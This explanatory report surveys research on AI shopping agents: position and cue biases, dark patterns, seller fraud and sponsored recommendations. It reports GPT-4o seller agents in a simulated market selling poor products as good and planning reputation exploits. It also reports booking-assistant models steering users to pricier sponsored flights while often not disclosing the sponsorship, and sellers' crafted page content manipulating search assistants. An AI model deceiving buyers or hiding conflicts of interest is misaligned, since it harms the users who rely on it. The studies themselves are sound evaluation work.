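Most of these results are chances of being picked, but the ACES formula can convert them into how much more a seller could charge. By this formula, a seller with an "Overall Pick" tag could raise its price by 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and be no less likely to be chosen than without the tag. But these increases are probably much larger than the modest price changes in the experiment.

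Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the amount directly. They define a cue's price-equivalent as the price premium that just cancels its pull on the agent, and find it like this:

1. Take two invented pairs of headphones with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications.
2. Add one sentence to the description of one pair.
3. Ask the model which pair it would recommend, "Left" or "Right".
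4. Do this 24 times, with each pair carrying the sentence in half the trials and the sentence appearing in the first listing half the time.
5. Raise the price of the pair with the sentence by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26%, with another 24 trials at each price.
6. Find the premium at which the model picks that pair half the time.

A cue's price-equivalent is the smallest premium at which the model picks the product with the cue in no more than half of trials. Testing one sentence on six pairs of products takes 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 trials. The whole audit took 113,472 trials and covered seven models and two product categories, headphones and coffee machines.

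At equal prices, GPT-4o recommended the headphones with the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials. This preference disappeared at a premium of 12.9%, so GPT-4o would usually recommend the "best-selling" pair at $145 over an otherwise identical one at $130, but not at $150.

The 12.9% lies between two tested prices, so Buecheler and colleagues estimated it by drawing a straight line between the results on either side. For example, with made-up results of 56% at a 12% premium and 16% at an 18% premium, the line reaches 50% at 12 + 6 × (56 − 50)/(56 − 16) = 12.9%.

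The table gives the price-equivalents of several sentences with GPT-4o.

| Sentence | Headphones | On a $130 pair | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | $2 | 1.8% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | $17 | 15.0% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | $28 | 21.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." ("coffee experts" for coffee machines) | 19.8% | $26 | 21.6% |
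| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 22.3% | $29 | Over 26% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | $2 | 1.5% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 2.0% | $3 | 1.5% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the serial number sentence nearly 100% of the time, as it did the best-selling ones. The serial number sentence was worth $3, but a test at equal prices would not have shown that, because almost any difference can decide the choice between otherwise identical products.

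An agent can choose one sales message more often at equal prices yet pay more for another. GPT-4o preferred headphones with "only a few left in stock" 95% of the time at equal prices, but switched when the alternative was about $2 cheaper. It chose "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" only 72% of the time, but still preferred it at a premium of $29. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the scarce headphones even at equal prices, choosing them in 19% of trials.

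The dollar amounts are less precise than they look, and the order of the cues is more reliable. The price-equivalent of the best-selling claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across individual pairs of headphones. Rewording the question to the model changed the effect of some strong cues by up to eight percentage points.

### How much does the model care about price?

A cue can have a high price-equivalent because it strongly affects a model's choices or because price barely affects them. If all models were equally sensitive to price, the cue that added the most points would have the highest price-equivalent. But suppose a cue adds two points to a product's score with each of two models. With the first, each 1% increase in price removes one point, so the cue is worth 2% of the price. With the second, each 1% increase removes only a tenth of a point, so the same cue is worth 20%.

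Buecheler and colleagues checked this by offering two identical products, without cues, at prices 10% apart.

| Model | Chose the more expensive product | Best-selling claim (10,000 customers) | Expert recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 13.4% | 14.0% |
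| Nova Micro | 44% | Over 110% | 1.9% |

Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, chose almost at random, so the 110% mostly reflects how little price affected its choices. Its users would overpay even if sellers wrote nothing persuasive. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were equally sensitive to price in this test, but an expert recommendation was worth 12 times as much with GPT-4o as with Claude.

Buecheler and colleagues also estimated the value of appearing first in price terms. It was worth at most 3.2% with the price-sensitive models, 14% with GPT-4o mini and over 80% with Nova Micro.

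The ACES figures were much higher. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. This is probably because the products in ACES differed. If two pairs of headphones are identical, the cheaper one is the better buy, so a small price difference decides the choice. In ACES, a 10% price rise would lower a product's chances of being chosen by only about 14% to 19%, because the agent also had brands, ratings and features to weigh. Products in real shops usually differ too, so position and cues may offset larger price differences there than a test with identical products suggests.

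### Are agents easier to sway than people?

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, are among the few to have tested people and agents on the same choices. Their software, ABxLab, intercepts a shop's web pages and changes them before the agent reads them, for example by adding "This product is a best seller!" under a product's name. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and put one of the products in the cart.

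The study included over 80,000 trials with 17 models, and 30 people each made 50 choices between the same pairs of products. The table shows how many percentage points each factor added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence | Added sentence, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | Not tested |
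| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The results of Cherep and colleagues don't quite support their conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure. The comparison averages the four factors, and much of the difference comes from agents' preference for higher ratings and lower prices, a preference most users would want them to have. In the only condition tested on people, the added sentences shifted the choices of nine of the 17 models less than they shifted people's. The larger effects in the last column come from pairs with equal ratings and prices, where little else could sway the choice.

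The human figures are also uncertain, since they come from 30 people and only the effect of the added sentence was statistically significant. People's tastes differ too, and if half of them prefer the look of one product and half the other, a badge or rating won't shift the total much. Copies of one model have the same preferences, so a cue that works on one tends to work on all.

The most effective sentence was "This product is Wirecutter's top pick", with the product category filled in (Wirecutter is a product review site). The second most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is a real discount, since it halves the price per item.

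### Writing for the agent

Sellers can use a language model to find wording that steers buyer agents toward their products. In ACES, Allouah and colleagues picked one product in each category and gave a second AI the shop page, the product's features and every product's sales. They asked it to rewrite the product's description without inventing anything, then ran the buyer agent again on the same 200 shuffled pages.

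A single rewrite of a product's text raised its market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most rewrites made no detectable difference, but about a quarter produced large gains, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for an iPhone cover with Gemini. These gains came from one attempt each, and a seller could keep trying. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine cues by their price equivalent and tested the best one again. It was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine.

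This work is called generative engine optimisation, by analogy with search engine optimisation. Much of it is harmless, and some may help buyers, for instance if a seller adds a missing detail such as battery life. Other sellers write text meant to manipulate the assistant. Buecheler and colleagues describe research by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) in which crafted page content made real search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competing ones. As more sellers did this, assistants recommended every product less often.

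Sellers could all end up planting such content even if none of them wanted to. As an invented example, suppose two headphone sellers each get 40 of every 100 recommendations, and the other 20 go elsewhere. If one seller plants such content, it gets 60 and its rival gets 15. If both do, each discredits the other and they get 25 each. Whatever its rival does, a seller gets more recommendations by planting the content (60 instead of 40, or 25 instead of 15), so both do it and both end up with fewer than the 40 they started with. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it shows why sellers are unlikely to stop by themselves. Users also lose, because the recommendations depend less on the headphones themselves.

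Even an honest cue can stop setting sellers apart once they all use it. If every seller truthfully writes "recommended by audio experts", a seller that leaves the phrase out will still be at a disadvantage.

### Bias or useful information?

An agent that responds to a cue isn't necessarily making a mistake. If 10,000 people really bought a pair of headphones, that is some evidence that the headphones work. The 12.9% premium, about $17, would be reasonable for someone who values a working pair at $130 if the claim lowered the chance of getting a useless one by about 13 percentage points. A reduction that large seems unlikely here, because both pairs already had the same star rating from the same number of customers, but the premium can't all be called bias.

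GPT-4o took some account of what the sentences meant. An endorsement from coffee experts was worth 21.6% on a coffee machine, while one from audio experts was worth only 1.9%. Changing "25% of shoppers" to "1 in 4 shoppers" in a listing made no difference.

GPT-4o's response to the sentence about returns is harder to defend, because it would pay over 20% more for one of two listings that gave the same information. If 9 out of 10 buyers keep a product, 1 out of 10 returns it. Llama 3.3 70B was indifferent between the two listings, so not every language model has this bias.

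How informative position is depends on how the page is ordered. In ACES it carried no information because the researchers shuffled the page. In a real shop, a high rank may mean that the seller paid for the placement, but it may also mean that customers liked the product, so an agent could sensibly use it to break a tie.

All of this assumes that the claims are true. Buecheler and colleagues stipulated that they were, but a seller can falsely write "chosen by over 10,000 customers" at no cost. Bansal and colleagues tested invented awards and customer reviews in their simulated market. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more of their payments to the businesses that used them.

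### Can the user tell the agent to ignore it?

Telling an agent to ignore position has little effect. Allouah and colleagues tried this with both the web page and the text list, and products at the top kept most of their advantage. When they also told the agent to prioritise price, it became much more price-sensitive and gave less weight to the "Overall Pick" tag, but some position bias remained.

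Instructions about what the user wants seem to work better. In ABxLab, the sentence "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts" nearly eliminated the effect of expert endorsements. But agents took such statements to extremes. When told that the user valued expert recommendations, they followed the endorsement almost every time and largely stopped considering price and ratings. If a user mentions one preference in passing, the agent may ignore the others.

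Providers can deal with position effects more reliably than users can. Their software could shuffle a product list before the model reads it. The model would still prefer a particular place in the list, but no single seller would benefit. The software could also make the agent wait for several offers before accepting one. Both changes are simple, but none of the studies tested them, and shuffling would discard any useful information in the ranking.

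### Do the results hold for newer models?

Nobody has run these experiments on Muse or Dots as people use them. The detailed ACES figures are for models from 2025, and the price-equivalents come mostly from GPT-4o, which is older. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues under the same title, reports the same general pattern for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position still affected models differently, the platform's endorsement helped, the sponsored tag hurt, and rewritten descriptions could raise sales.

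The findings on plain errors are probably the most dated. Newer models in ACES were better at following instructions and at spotting the cheaper of two identical products, and Wadi and Ma's results suggest that more reasoning reduces position bias. There is less reason to expect agents to stop responding to endorsements and sales claims, because they are partly responding to information. In ABxLab, order had little effect on GPT-5's choices when ratings and prices were equal, but an added sentence still raised a product's chance of being chosen by 53 percentage points.

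The exact numbers from one model shouldn't be applied to another. The value of the same best-selling claim differed by a factor of seven between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, and one update to Gemini reversed its row preference. Meta can also change Muse after a seller has tuned a listing to it, and the seller may first learn of the change from its sales figures.

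## Do deceptive pages and false claims fool agents?

AI buyer agents fall for many of the dark patterns that shops already use on people, and they are worst at spotting inconspicuous ones, such as a pre-ticked box that adds a warranty. Dark patterns are interfaces designed to make users do something they did not intend, so truthful badges and sales claims don't count, however persuasive.

Agents will often meet dark patterns. A 2024 review by consumer protection agencies found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined (cited in Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*).

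### How a dark pattern works on an agent

An agent shops in a loop. It observes the page through a screenshot, the page's code or both. It plans by sending this observation and the user's request to a language model, which picks the next step. It then acts, for example by clicking a button, and observes the page again. Dark patterns interfere at different points in this loop.

| Dark pattern | Example | How it affects an agent |
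|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | A $9 fee appears only after a click on "See details" | The agent never observes the fee |
| Trick wording | A button says "I do not want no notifications" | The agent reads the words but plans the wrong response |
| False urgency | A timer counts down to the end of an offer that never ends | The agent stops comparing, or treats the deadline as a reason to buy |
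| Preselected extra | The shop has already ticked a two-year warranty | The agent has to act to avoid it, although its task already looks finished |
| Obstruction | Joining a membership scheme takes one click and declining takes five | The agent takes the quickest way back to its task |

An agent can recognise a trick and still fall for it. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) describes an agent that was asked a question beginning "Do you oppose not allowing us to share your personal information". The agent recognised the double negative as deceptive, worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow", and decided that it didn't want to allow sharing, but then chose "yes", which allowed it.

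### Agents and people on real shopping sites

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents and 29 people on 55 real websites, including Amazon, IKEA and Domino's. A browser extension added dark patterns to the live pages as they loaded. The 313 tasks included finding a particular jacket and putting it in the cart. The people thought they were in a study of online shopping, and 25 of them believed the added designs came from the websites.

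Three of the agents were versions of Browser Use, an open-source program, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were OpenAI's and Anthropic's own computer-using agents. The table shows how often people and agents avoided each dark pattern.

| Dark pattern | People | Range for the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent button for the shop's preferred option | 100% | 95–100% |
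| Unwanted step that looks compulsory, such as downloading an app | 92% | 83–92% |
| Fake popularity claim | 91% | 93–94% |
| Pop-up ad | 86% | 66–100% |
| Guilt-inducing wording | 85% | 83–97% |
| Ad disguised as part of the page | 60% | 45–84% |
| Trick wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| Preselected extra | 44% | 13–37% |
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–15% |
| All nine | 68% | 62–68% |

People told Guo and colleagues that they dismiss offers by reflex, without reading them. This habit protects them from pop-ups, which they only need to close, but not from pre-ticked boxes or hidden fees, which cost them money unless they take an extra step. Agents have a similar problem with these boxes and fees, because they can finish the task without dealing with either.

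The figure for hidden information probably makes both people and agents look worse than they are. Guo and colleagues counted a failure whenever a person or agent didn't click to reveal the hidden text, but many tasks ended with the product in the cart, so a buyer might still have noticed the fee at checkout. They found no statistically significant difference between people and agents on any single pattern, but with only about 35 tasks per pattern, they could easily have missed a real difference, for example on preselected extras.

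The agents' inputs affected how they handled deceptive pages. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents used only screenshots and often missed the faint close button on a pop-up. Browser Use also reads the page's code, which helped it find the button. But it sometimes drew a box around a disguised ad and left the small "Advertisement" label outside, so the model may have taken the ad for an ordinary button.

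### Why weak agents can look safe

An agent can also avoid a dark pattern by not getting far enough in its task to encounter it. Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena, a set of four mock websites (a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal) with dark patterns they could switch on and off. They ran six agents, all using GPT-4o, three times on each of 88 combinations of a task and one dark pattern. On average, the agents fell for the dark pattern 41% of the time.

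| Agent | Fell for the dark pattern | Completed the task without falling for it |
|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72% | 16% |
| Browser Use | 69% | 14% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 16% |
| VisualWebArena | 31% | 13% |
| WebArena | 15% | 18% |
| Agent-E | 12% | 22% |

Agent-E looks six times safer than Skyvern in the first column, but in two-thirds of its runs it avoided the dark pattern and also failed the task. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of such failures and found that in most, the agent had got stuck or given up early. The last column shows the result a user wants, and the six agents differ much less there.

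Ersoy and colleagues also tested three agents with and without vision. All three completed fewer tasks with vision, and two of them fell for more dark patterns. Agents also had trouble when several dark patterns were combined. Browser Use ignored a political ad when it was the only dark pattern on a news site, but clicked the ad's "donate now" button when three pop-ups were active too. Unlike a person, the agent could click on things behind an open pop-up.

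### Do more capable models do better?

Cuvin and colleagues found that agents fell for dark patterns more often than people did. Their *DECEPTICON* tests had 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Agents fell for 60% to 79% of the dark patterns on the generated sites and 55% to 71% on the real ones, compared with 31% and 33% for a group of 200 people. Without dark patterns, the agents completed at least 98% of the generated tasks. The failure rate of Qwen-2.5-VL rose from 39% to 74% as the model grew from 3 billion parameters to 72 billion, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 38% to 71% when it could reason for longer.

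Part of this increase may come from weak models failing early. In about half of its TrickyArena runs, the smallest Qwen model neither reached the user's goal nor fell for the dark pattern. But more reasoning can also lead an agent to fall for a dark pattern. When Gemini had to buy the best air fryer, a pop-up urged it to buy "Air Fryer B" before it was gone. With little reasoning, Gemini dismissed this as "classic marketing" and chose another product. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later treated the message as a possible sign of quality and bought Air Fryer B.

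People did about equally well in *DECEPTICON* and *SusBench*, but the two papers disagree about agents. They differ most on fake popularity claims, which agents nearly always resisted in *SusBench* but fell for 60% to 94% of the time in *DECEPTICON*. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In the example *SusBench* gives, the claim promotes a free trial that the user never requested, which is easy to decline. If the user asks for "the best" product, a popularity claim looks like relevant information.

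Results for later models are more encouraging. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, in mock marketplaces where exactly one product was best for the user. The pages contained only true statements, and the agent could find every fact before paying, so the pages could mislead by delay and emphasis but not by lying. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, bought the best product every time when the shop used no steering. That rate fell to 83% when the shop revealed part of the price late, 90% with preselected or bundled extras, 95% with obstruction and 98% with messages about scarcity and popularity.

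When Li and colleagues combined these with four other kinds of steering, including paid placement, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 52% of the time, and 90% of the time with more reasoning. GPT-5, which is a year older, bought it 0% of the time on the low reasoning setting. More capable models seem to resist truthful steering better, at least in a catalogue of about 70 products. With 2,112 products, even GPT-5.6 Sol on high reasoning stopped at the first page of results and never bought the best product.

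Revealing prices late still worked well on a smaller version, GPT-5.6 Terra. The search results showed the true price of a basic product, but the user needed a more expensive version whose price appeared only on the product page. Terra bought this product instead of the best one in 35 of 60 runs.

Some agents fail because they don't check at all. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) raised the checkout total to 20% above the correct amount. They warned five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that websites might not be trustworthy, but every agent that reached the checkout went ahead with the purchase. The agents also went ahead every time the shop had added an unrequested item, such as a donation, to the cart.

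### Did anyone design these pages for agents?

Most of the dark patterns in these tests copy designs that shops use on people. *SusBench*, TrickyArena and *CAVEAT* took theirs from collections or studies of existing practices. *DECEPTICON* is a partial exception, because the program that generated its pages used an agent's results to make the dark patterns harder to avoid. Cuvin and colleagues ran this step only once so that the pages wouldn't be tailored to that agent, and agents did almost as badly on the copies of real sites as on the generated pages.

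Shi and colleagues tested designs aimed more directly at models. They changed where a link led without changing how it looked, so the only clue was in the page's code. Four of the five models followed the link every time, even when given detailed safety rules. The researchers also had a language model write pop-ups to fit the user's request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked on 62% of the ordinary discount pop-ups and all of the personalised ones, while GPT-5.1 almost never clicked on either. A real shop wouldn't normally see the user's request, but it could infer much of it from the agent's searches.

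None of these studies identifies a real seller that has aimed a dark pattern at agents. Sellers may see little need to as long as existing designs work on both people and agents, and an outsider would struggle to tell which of the two a pre-ticked box was meant for. But a seller that tested its pages on the models behind popular agents might, for instance, find a place to put the word "Advertisement" where people see it but an agent's software crops it out.

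### When the seller lies about the product

Buyers can spot a pre-ticked box by reading the page carefully, but they have to rely on things like ratings to judge whether a seller will ship worse headphones than the ones listed. Sellers can exploit weaknesses in the rating system.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o. They ran it five times, for ten rounds each. Prices were fixed, but sellers chose the quality of their products and what to advertise. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

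| What the seller does | Price | Cost | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product honestly | $8 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Sells a poor product honestly | $3 | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as a good one | $8 | $2 | $6 | −$4 |

Before the sellers acted, Lei and colleagues questioned them to find out whether they meant to exploit five known weaknesses:

- All of them planned to cheat near the end, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them.
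- 63% showed an intention to drop a bad reputation by returning under a new identity.
- 43% meant to exploit the early rounds, before any ratings were visible.
- 23% meant to build a reputation on cheap sales and then cheat on more valuable ones.
- 16% meant to use the delay before new bad ratings appeared.

The sellers cheated less than these intentions suggest. On average, 46 of the 357 sales in each run, or 13%, were poor products sold as good ones.

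Lei and colleagues say that the sellers did this "without explicit instruction". That is true, but the instructions made profit the sellers' sole objective and allowed them to advertise any quality. The buyers also had plenty of money and bought everything on offer, so bad ratings never lost a seller a sale, and cheating every time was the most profitable strategy. Human sellers exploit ratings too. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in which sellers' negative feedback rose 44% before they left the site.

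The buyers' behaviour is at least as worrying for users, because these agents kept buying from a market where some sellers were cheating them. Other models might be more careful, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was with the invented awards and reviews in Bansal and colleagues' simulation.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit. A seller that advertised a good product could stake $8, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the stake if it was false. A cheat who lost a challenge would lose $2 ($8 − $2 − $8). If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, cheating earns an average of $(6 − 8p), which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when p is above 1/4.

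With deposits available, false sales fell to 14 out of 462 per run, or 3%. Deposits helped much less when Lei and colleagues put the sellers under pressure from a price war: there were 8 false sales per run with deposits and 10 without. The scheme also needs someone to establish the truth after the sale, which is easy if the headphones lack a listed feature but much harder if the seller claimed they would last for years.

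### Which defences work?

The simplest defence against a deceptive page is to warn the agent in its instructions. Ersoy and colleagues tested increasingly detailed warnings on two tasks. The most detailed warning, which named the dark pattern and explained how to avoid it, cut the agents' failure rate by about 32%, but they still failed 43% of the time. Users also usually can't name the dark pattern in advance.

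Shi and colleagues compared their brief warning with a list of safety rules that told the agent to check the items and the total before paying. Cuvin and colleagues tried using the agent's instructions to describe dark patterns, and also tried having a second model inspect each page and point them out. Li and colleagues changed how the agent works. Their software makes it write down the user's requirements before browsing and offers it a tool to check, before paying, whether it has searched enough and whether any missing fact could change the choice.

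| Defence | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of dark patterns (Cuvin and colleagues) | Reached the user's goal, average of four agents | 23% | 43% |
| Second model that points them out (Cuvin and colleagues) | Same | 23% | 58% |
| Safety rules (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-5.1 accepted an unrequested item | 100% | 11% |
| Safety rules (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-5.1 accepted an inflated total | 100% | 100% |
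| Advice to search widely and verify (Li and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra bought the best product | 12% | 30% |
| Written requirements and checking tool (Li and colleagues) | Same | 12% | 67% |

The tests differ too much to rank the defenses across studies, but within each study a separate check worked better than advice. In Li and colleagues' test, the extra running time doesn't explain the difference. The agent took 2.2 times as long as usual with advice and 2.6 times as long with the checking software, but the software helped far more. The software helped Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, much less, and that model still bought the best product only 4% of the time.

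Safety rules can also stop the purchase. When the shop added an unrequested item, such as a donation, GPT-5.1 completed 53% of its orders with the brief warning but only 9% with the rules, because it usually gave up on the order instead of removing the item.

Ordinary software in the agent's wallet could do some of these checks without a language model. It could compare the items in the cart with the request, add up the prices, shipping and tax, and refuse to pay if the total was wrong. This would catch the inflated total that GPT-5.1 always missed, but not trick wording or a fee that the shop lists openly but only at the last step.

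The user can also check the purchase. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang and colleagues, 2025), an exploratory study mentioned by Guo and colleagues, compared agents with people on artificial websites and examined the role of human oversight. The people in *SusBench* missed more than half of the preselected extras, so watching the agent browse may not help much. An approval screen like the one in ChatGPT Wallet makes checking easier because it lists a warranty as an item with a price. It gives less protection against a free trial that becomes a paid subscription, because the total is correct when the user approves it.

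## What happens when sellers pay for rank or recommendation?

Paid placement is a higher rank or a recommendation that a seller has paid for. It creates a conflict of interest for a marketplace, which can sell the positions agents are most likely to buy from. An agent provider also has a conflict if it takes money from the sellers its agent recommends. The provider's conflict is probably worse for users, because they rely on the agent to judge the offers. In an experiment with 23 language models, 18 recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price more than half the time when given a mild instruction to favour sponsors.

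### When a marketplace sells rank

The ACES experiments showed that agents favour some places on a page over others, so a marketplace can charge sellers for those places. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a marketplace and six sellers that learn by trial and error to profit from this preference. The buyer agent was a formula with fixed biases, and the simulation used no language model.

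The sellers' prices were fixed too. The best product had a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, which left the user a surplus of 0.41. The worst had a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32, so it left the user 0.12 worse off. Each round went like this:

1. The marketplace chose w, the weight of sellers' bids in the ranking. It also chose a rule for awarding a badge and whether to add a decoy, a poor alternative that makes another product look better.
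2. Each seller chose how aggressively to tune its description to the agent, from 0 to 3, and how much to bid for rank, from 0 to 2.
3. The marketplace ranked the products by (1 − w) × quality + w × bid/2.
4. The agent scored every product and bought one, with higher scores more likely to win.
5. The winning seller paid its bid, the marketplace kept half of that payment, and all of them updated their strategies.

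The agent's score for a product was

0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

The bonuses represent the biases. A place in the top three added 0.90 to the score, and first place added another 0.40. A badge added 1.20, a decoy 0.40 and a tuned description up to 1.50, while a "sponsored" label subtracted 0.35. The same formula as in ACES converted the scores into probabilities.

The marketplace and sellers used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action will earn. After each round, the estimate for the action just taken changes:

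new estimate = old estimate + 0.12 × (profit + 0.90 × best estimate for the next round − old estimate)

If the old estimate is 0.10, the profit is 0.15 and the best next estimate is 0.20, the new estimate is 0.128. The learners usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tried a random one. Affonso ran 100 simulations of 20,000 rounds and measured the last 8,000 rounds of each.

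| Who learned | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: ranking by quality, honest descriptions | 0.303 | |
| Marketplace only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only, with ranking by quality | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When the sellers and the marketplace both learned, surplus fell by more than twice the 17.4% expected from adding their separate effects. Affonso's explanation is that the marketplace decides which products get the positions the agent favours, and tuned descriptions work best in those positions. Tuning therefore mostly helps the best product when the marketplace ranks by quality, but it can help a bad one when the marketplace ranks by bids. With both learning, the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

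### How much of this follows from the assumptions?

The result for sellers alone follows almost directly from the formula. Tuning a description costs a seller nothing in this model, so all six have reason to tune fully. Doing so adds 1.50 to the score of the top product but only about 0.77 to one in the middle. If all six tune fully, the formula gives a surplus of 0.34, close to the simulated 0.333. Affonso instead suggests that better sellers have more money to spend on descriptions, but the model doesn't include any such spending.

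The result for the marketplace alone is doubtful. The marketplace earns money only from bids, and the sellers never bid in this condition, so it earns nothing whatever it does and has nothing to learn from. A marketplace that picked its options at random would leave the user a surplus of about 0.23, close to the reported 0.222. The 27.0% fall therefore looks like the effect of arbitrary choices, which also undermines the claim that joint learning does twice the expected damage.

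Affonso also fixed the weight on bids and let only the sellers learn. Their learning raised consumer surplus by 7% to 9% at every weight from 0 to 0.67, but cut it by 69% when rank depended entirely on bids. Affonso describes this as a switch that the marketplace controls. Another explanation is that bidding is rarely profitable. The lower bid costs the winner 0.30, while the sellers' margins run from 0.27 to 0.34, so the three worst sellers would lose money on every sale they won with a bid. The higher bid costs 0.60, more than any seller's margin.

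Sellers therefore have little reason to bid. If nobody bids, quality decides the order as long as it has any weight. When payments have a weight of 1, all six sellers tie, and the order depends on how the program sorts ties. If it listed them from worst to best, with the badge still on the best product, surplus would fall by roughly 70%. In a real marketplace, many sellers are willing to pay for rank, so this threshold is a poor guide to how much weight the marketplace could give to payments without harming users.

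The assumed biases matter even more. Quality and price together put the best product's score only 0.05 above the worst one's, while first place adds 1.30. Affonso found that the extra harm from joint learning almost vanished when the agent had no biases, and took this as confirmation that the biases cause it. But in this model, the biases are also the main reason the agent ever buys good products. Without them, it picks almost at random and the user gets about 0.14, less than the 0.191 the user gets from the biased agent when everyone is exploiting it.

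Real agents aren't so indifferent, and those in ACES responded strongly to prices and ratings. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm fell from 19.7 percentage points to 10.6. The extra harm also depends on how strong the biases are. When Affonso made them all 50% stronger, joint learning did less harm than the sum of the separate effects.

"Vertical tacit collusion" is a poor name for this behavior. In tacit collusion, rivals often keep prices high because each expects the others to punish a price cut. Here prices never change and nobody punishes anyone. According to Affonso, the sellers' profits even fall, whereas a cartel normally raises its members' profits. Affonso also writes that the marketplace and sellers don't respond to each other's actions, but in the simulation they all see recent average bids and tuning, and can choose their actions accordingly.

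It is still quite plausible that paid placement will lead an agent to buy worse products if the agent follows rank and the marketplace stops using quality to decide rank. How much worse depends on the agent and on whether it can buy elsewhere, which Affonso's agent could not.

### When the agent's provider has sponsors

An agent provider can favour a seller by telling the agent to, without exploiting a bias. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Washington tested how models respond to such an instruction. They had each model act as a booking assistant for a travel company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt (the company's standing instructions) encouraged the model to favour those airlines but didn't require it to.

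The model then had to recommend one of two flights. In the version that *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reproduced from the original prompts, the user wants to get to Mumbai. The sponsored flight costs $1,200 to $1,500, and an unsponsored flight on a similar schedule costs $500 to $700.

Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. In a separate test, they checked whether the model would bring up the sponsored flight after the user had chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the condition, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every trial. The last column of the table covers only the replies that brought up the sponsored flight.

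| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3 Next 80B | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

Claude was the least likely of these five to recommend the expensive flight but also the least likely to mention the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so a user could check every fact in the reply and still not learn why the assistant had brought up that airline.

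Several things changed the rates:

- **The user's apparent wealth.** On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.
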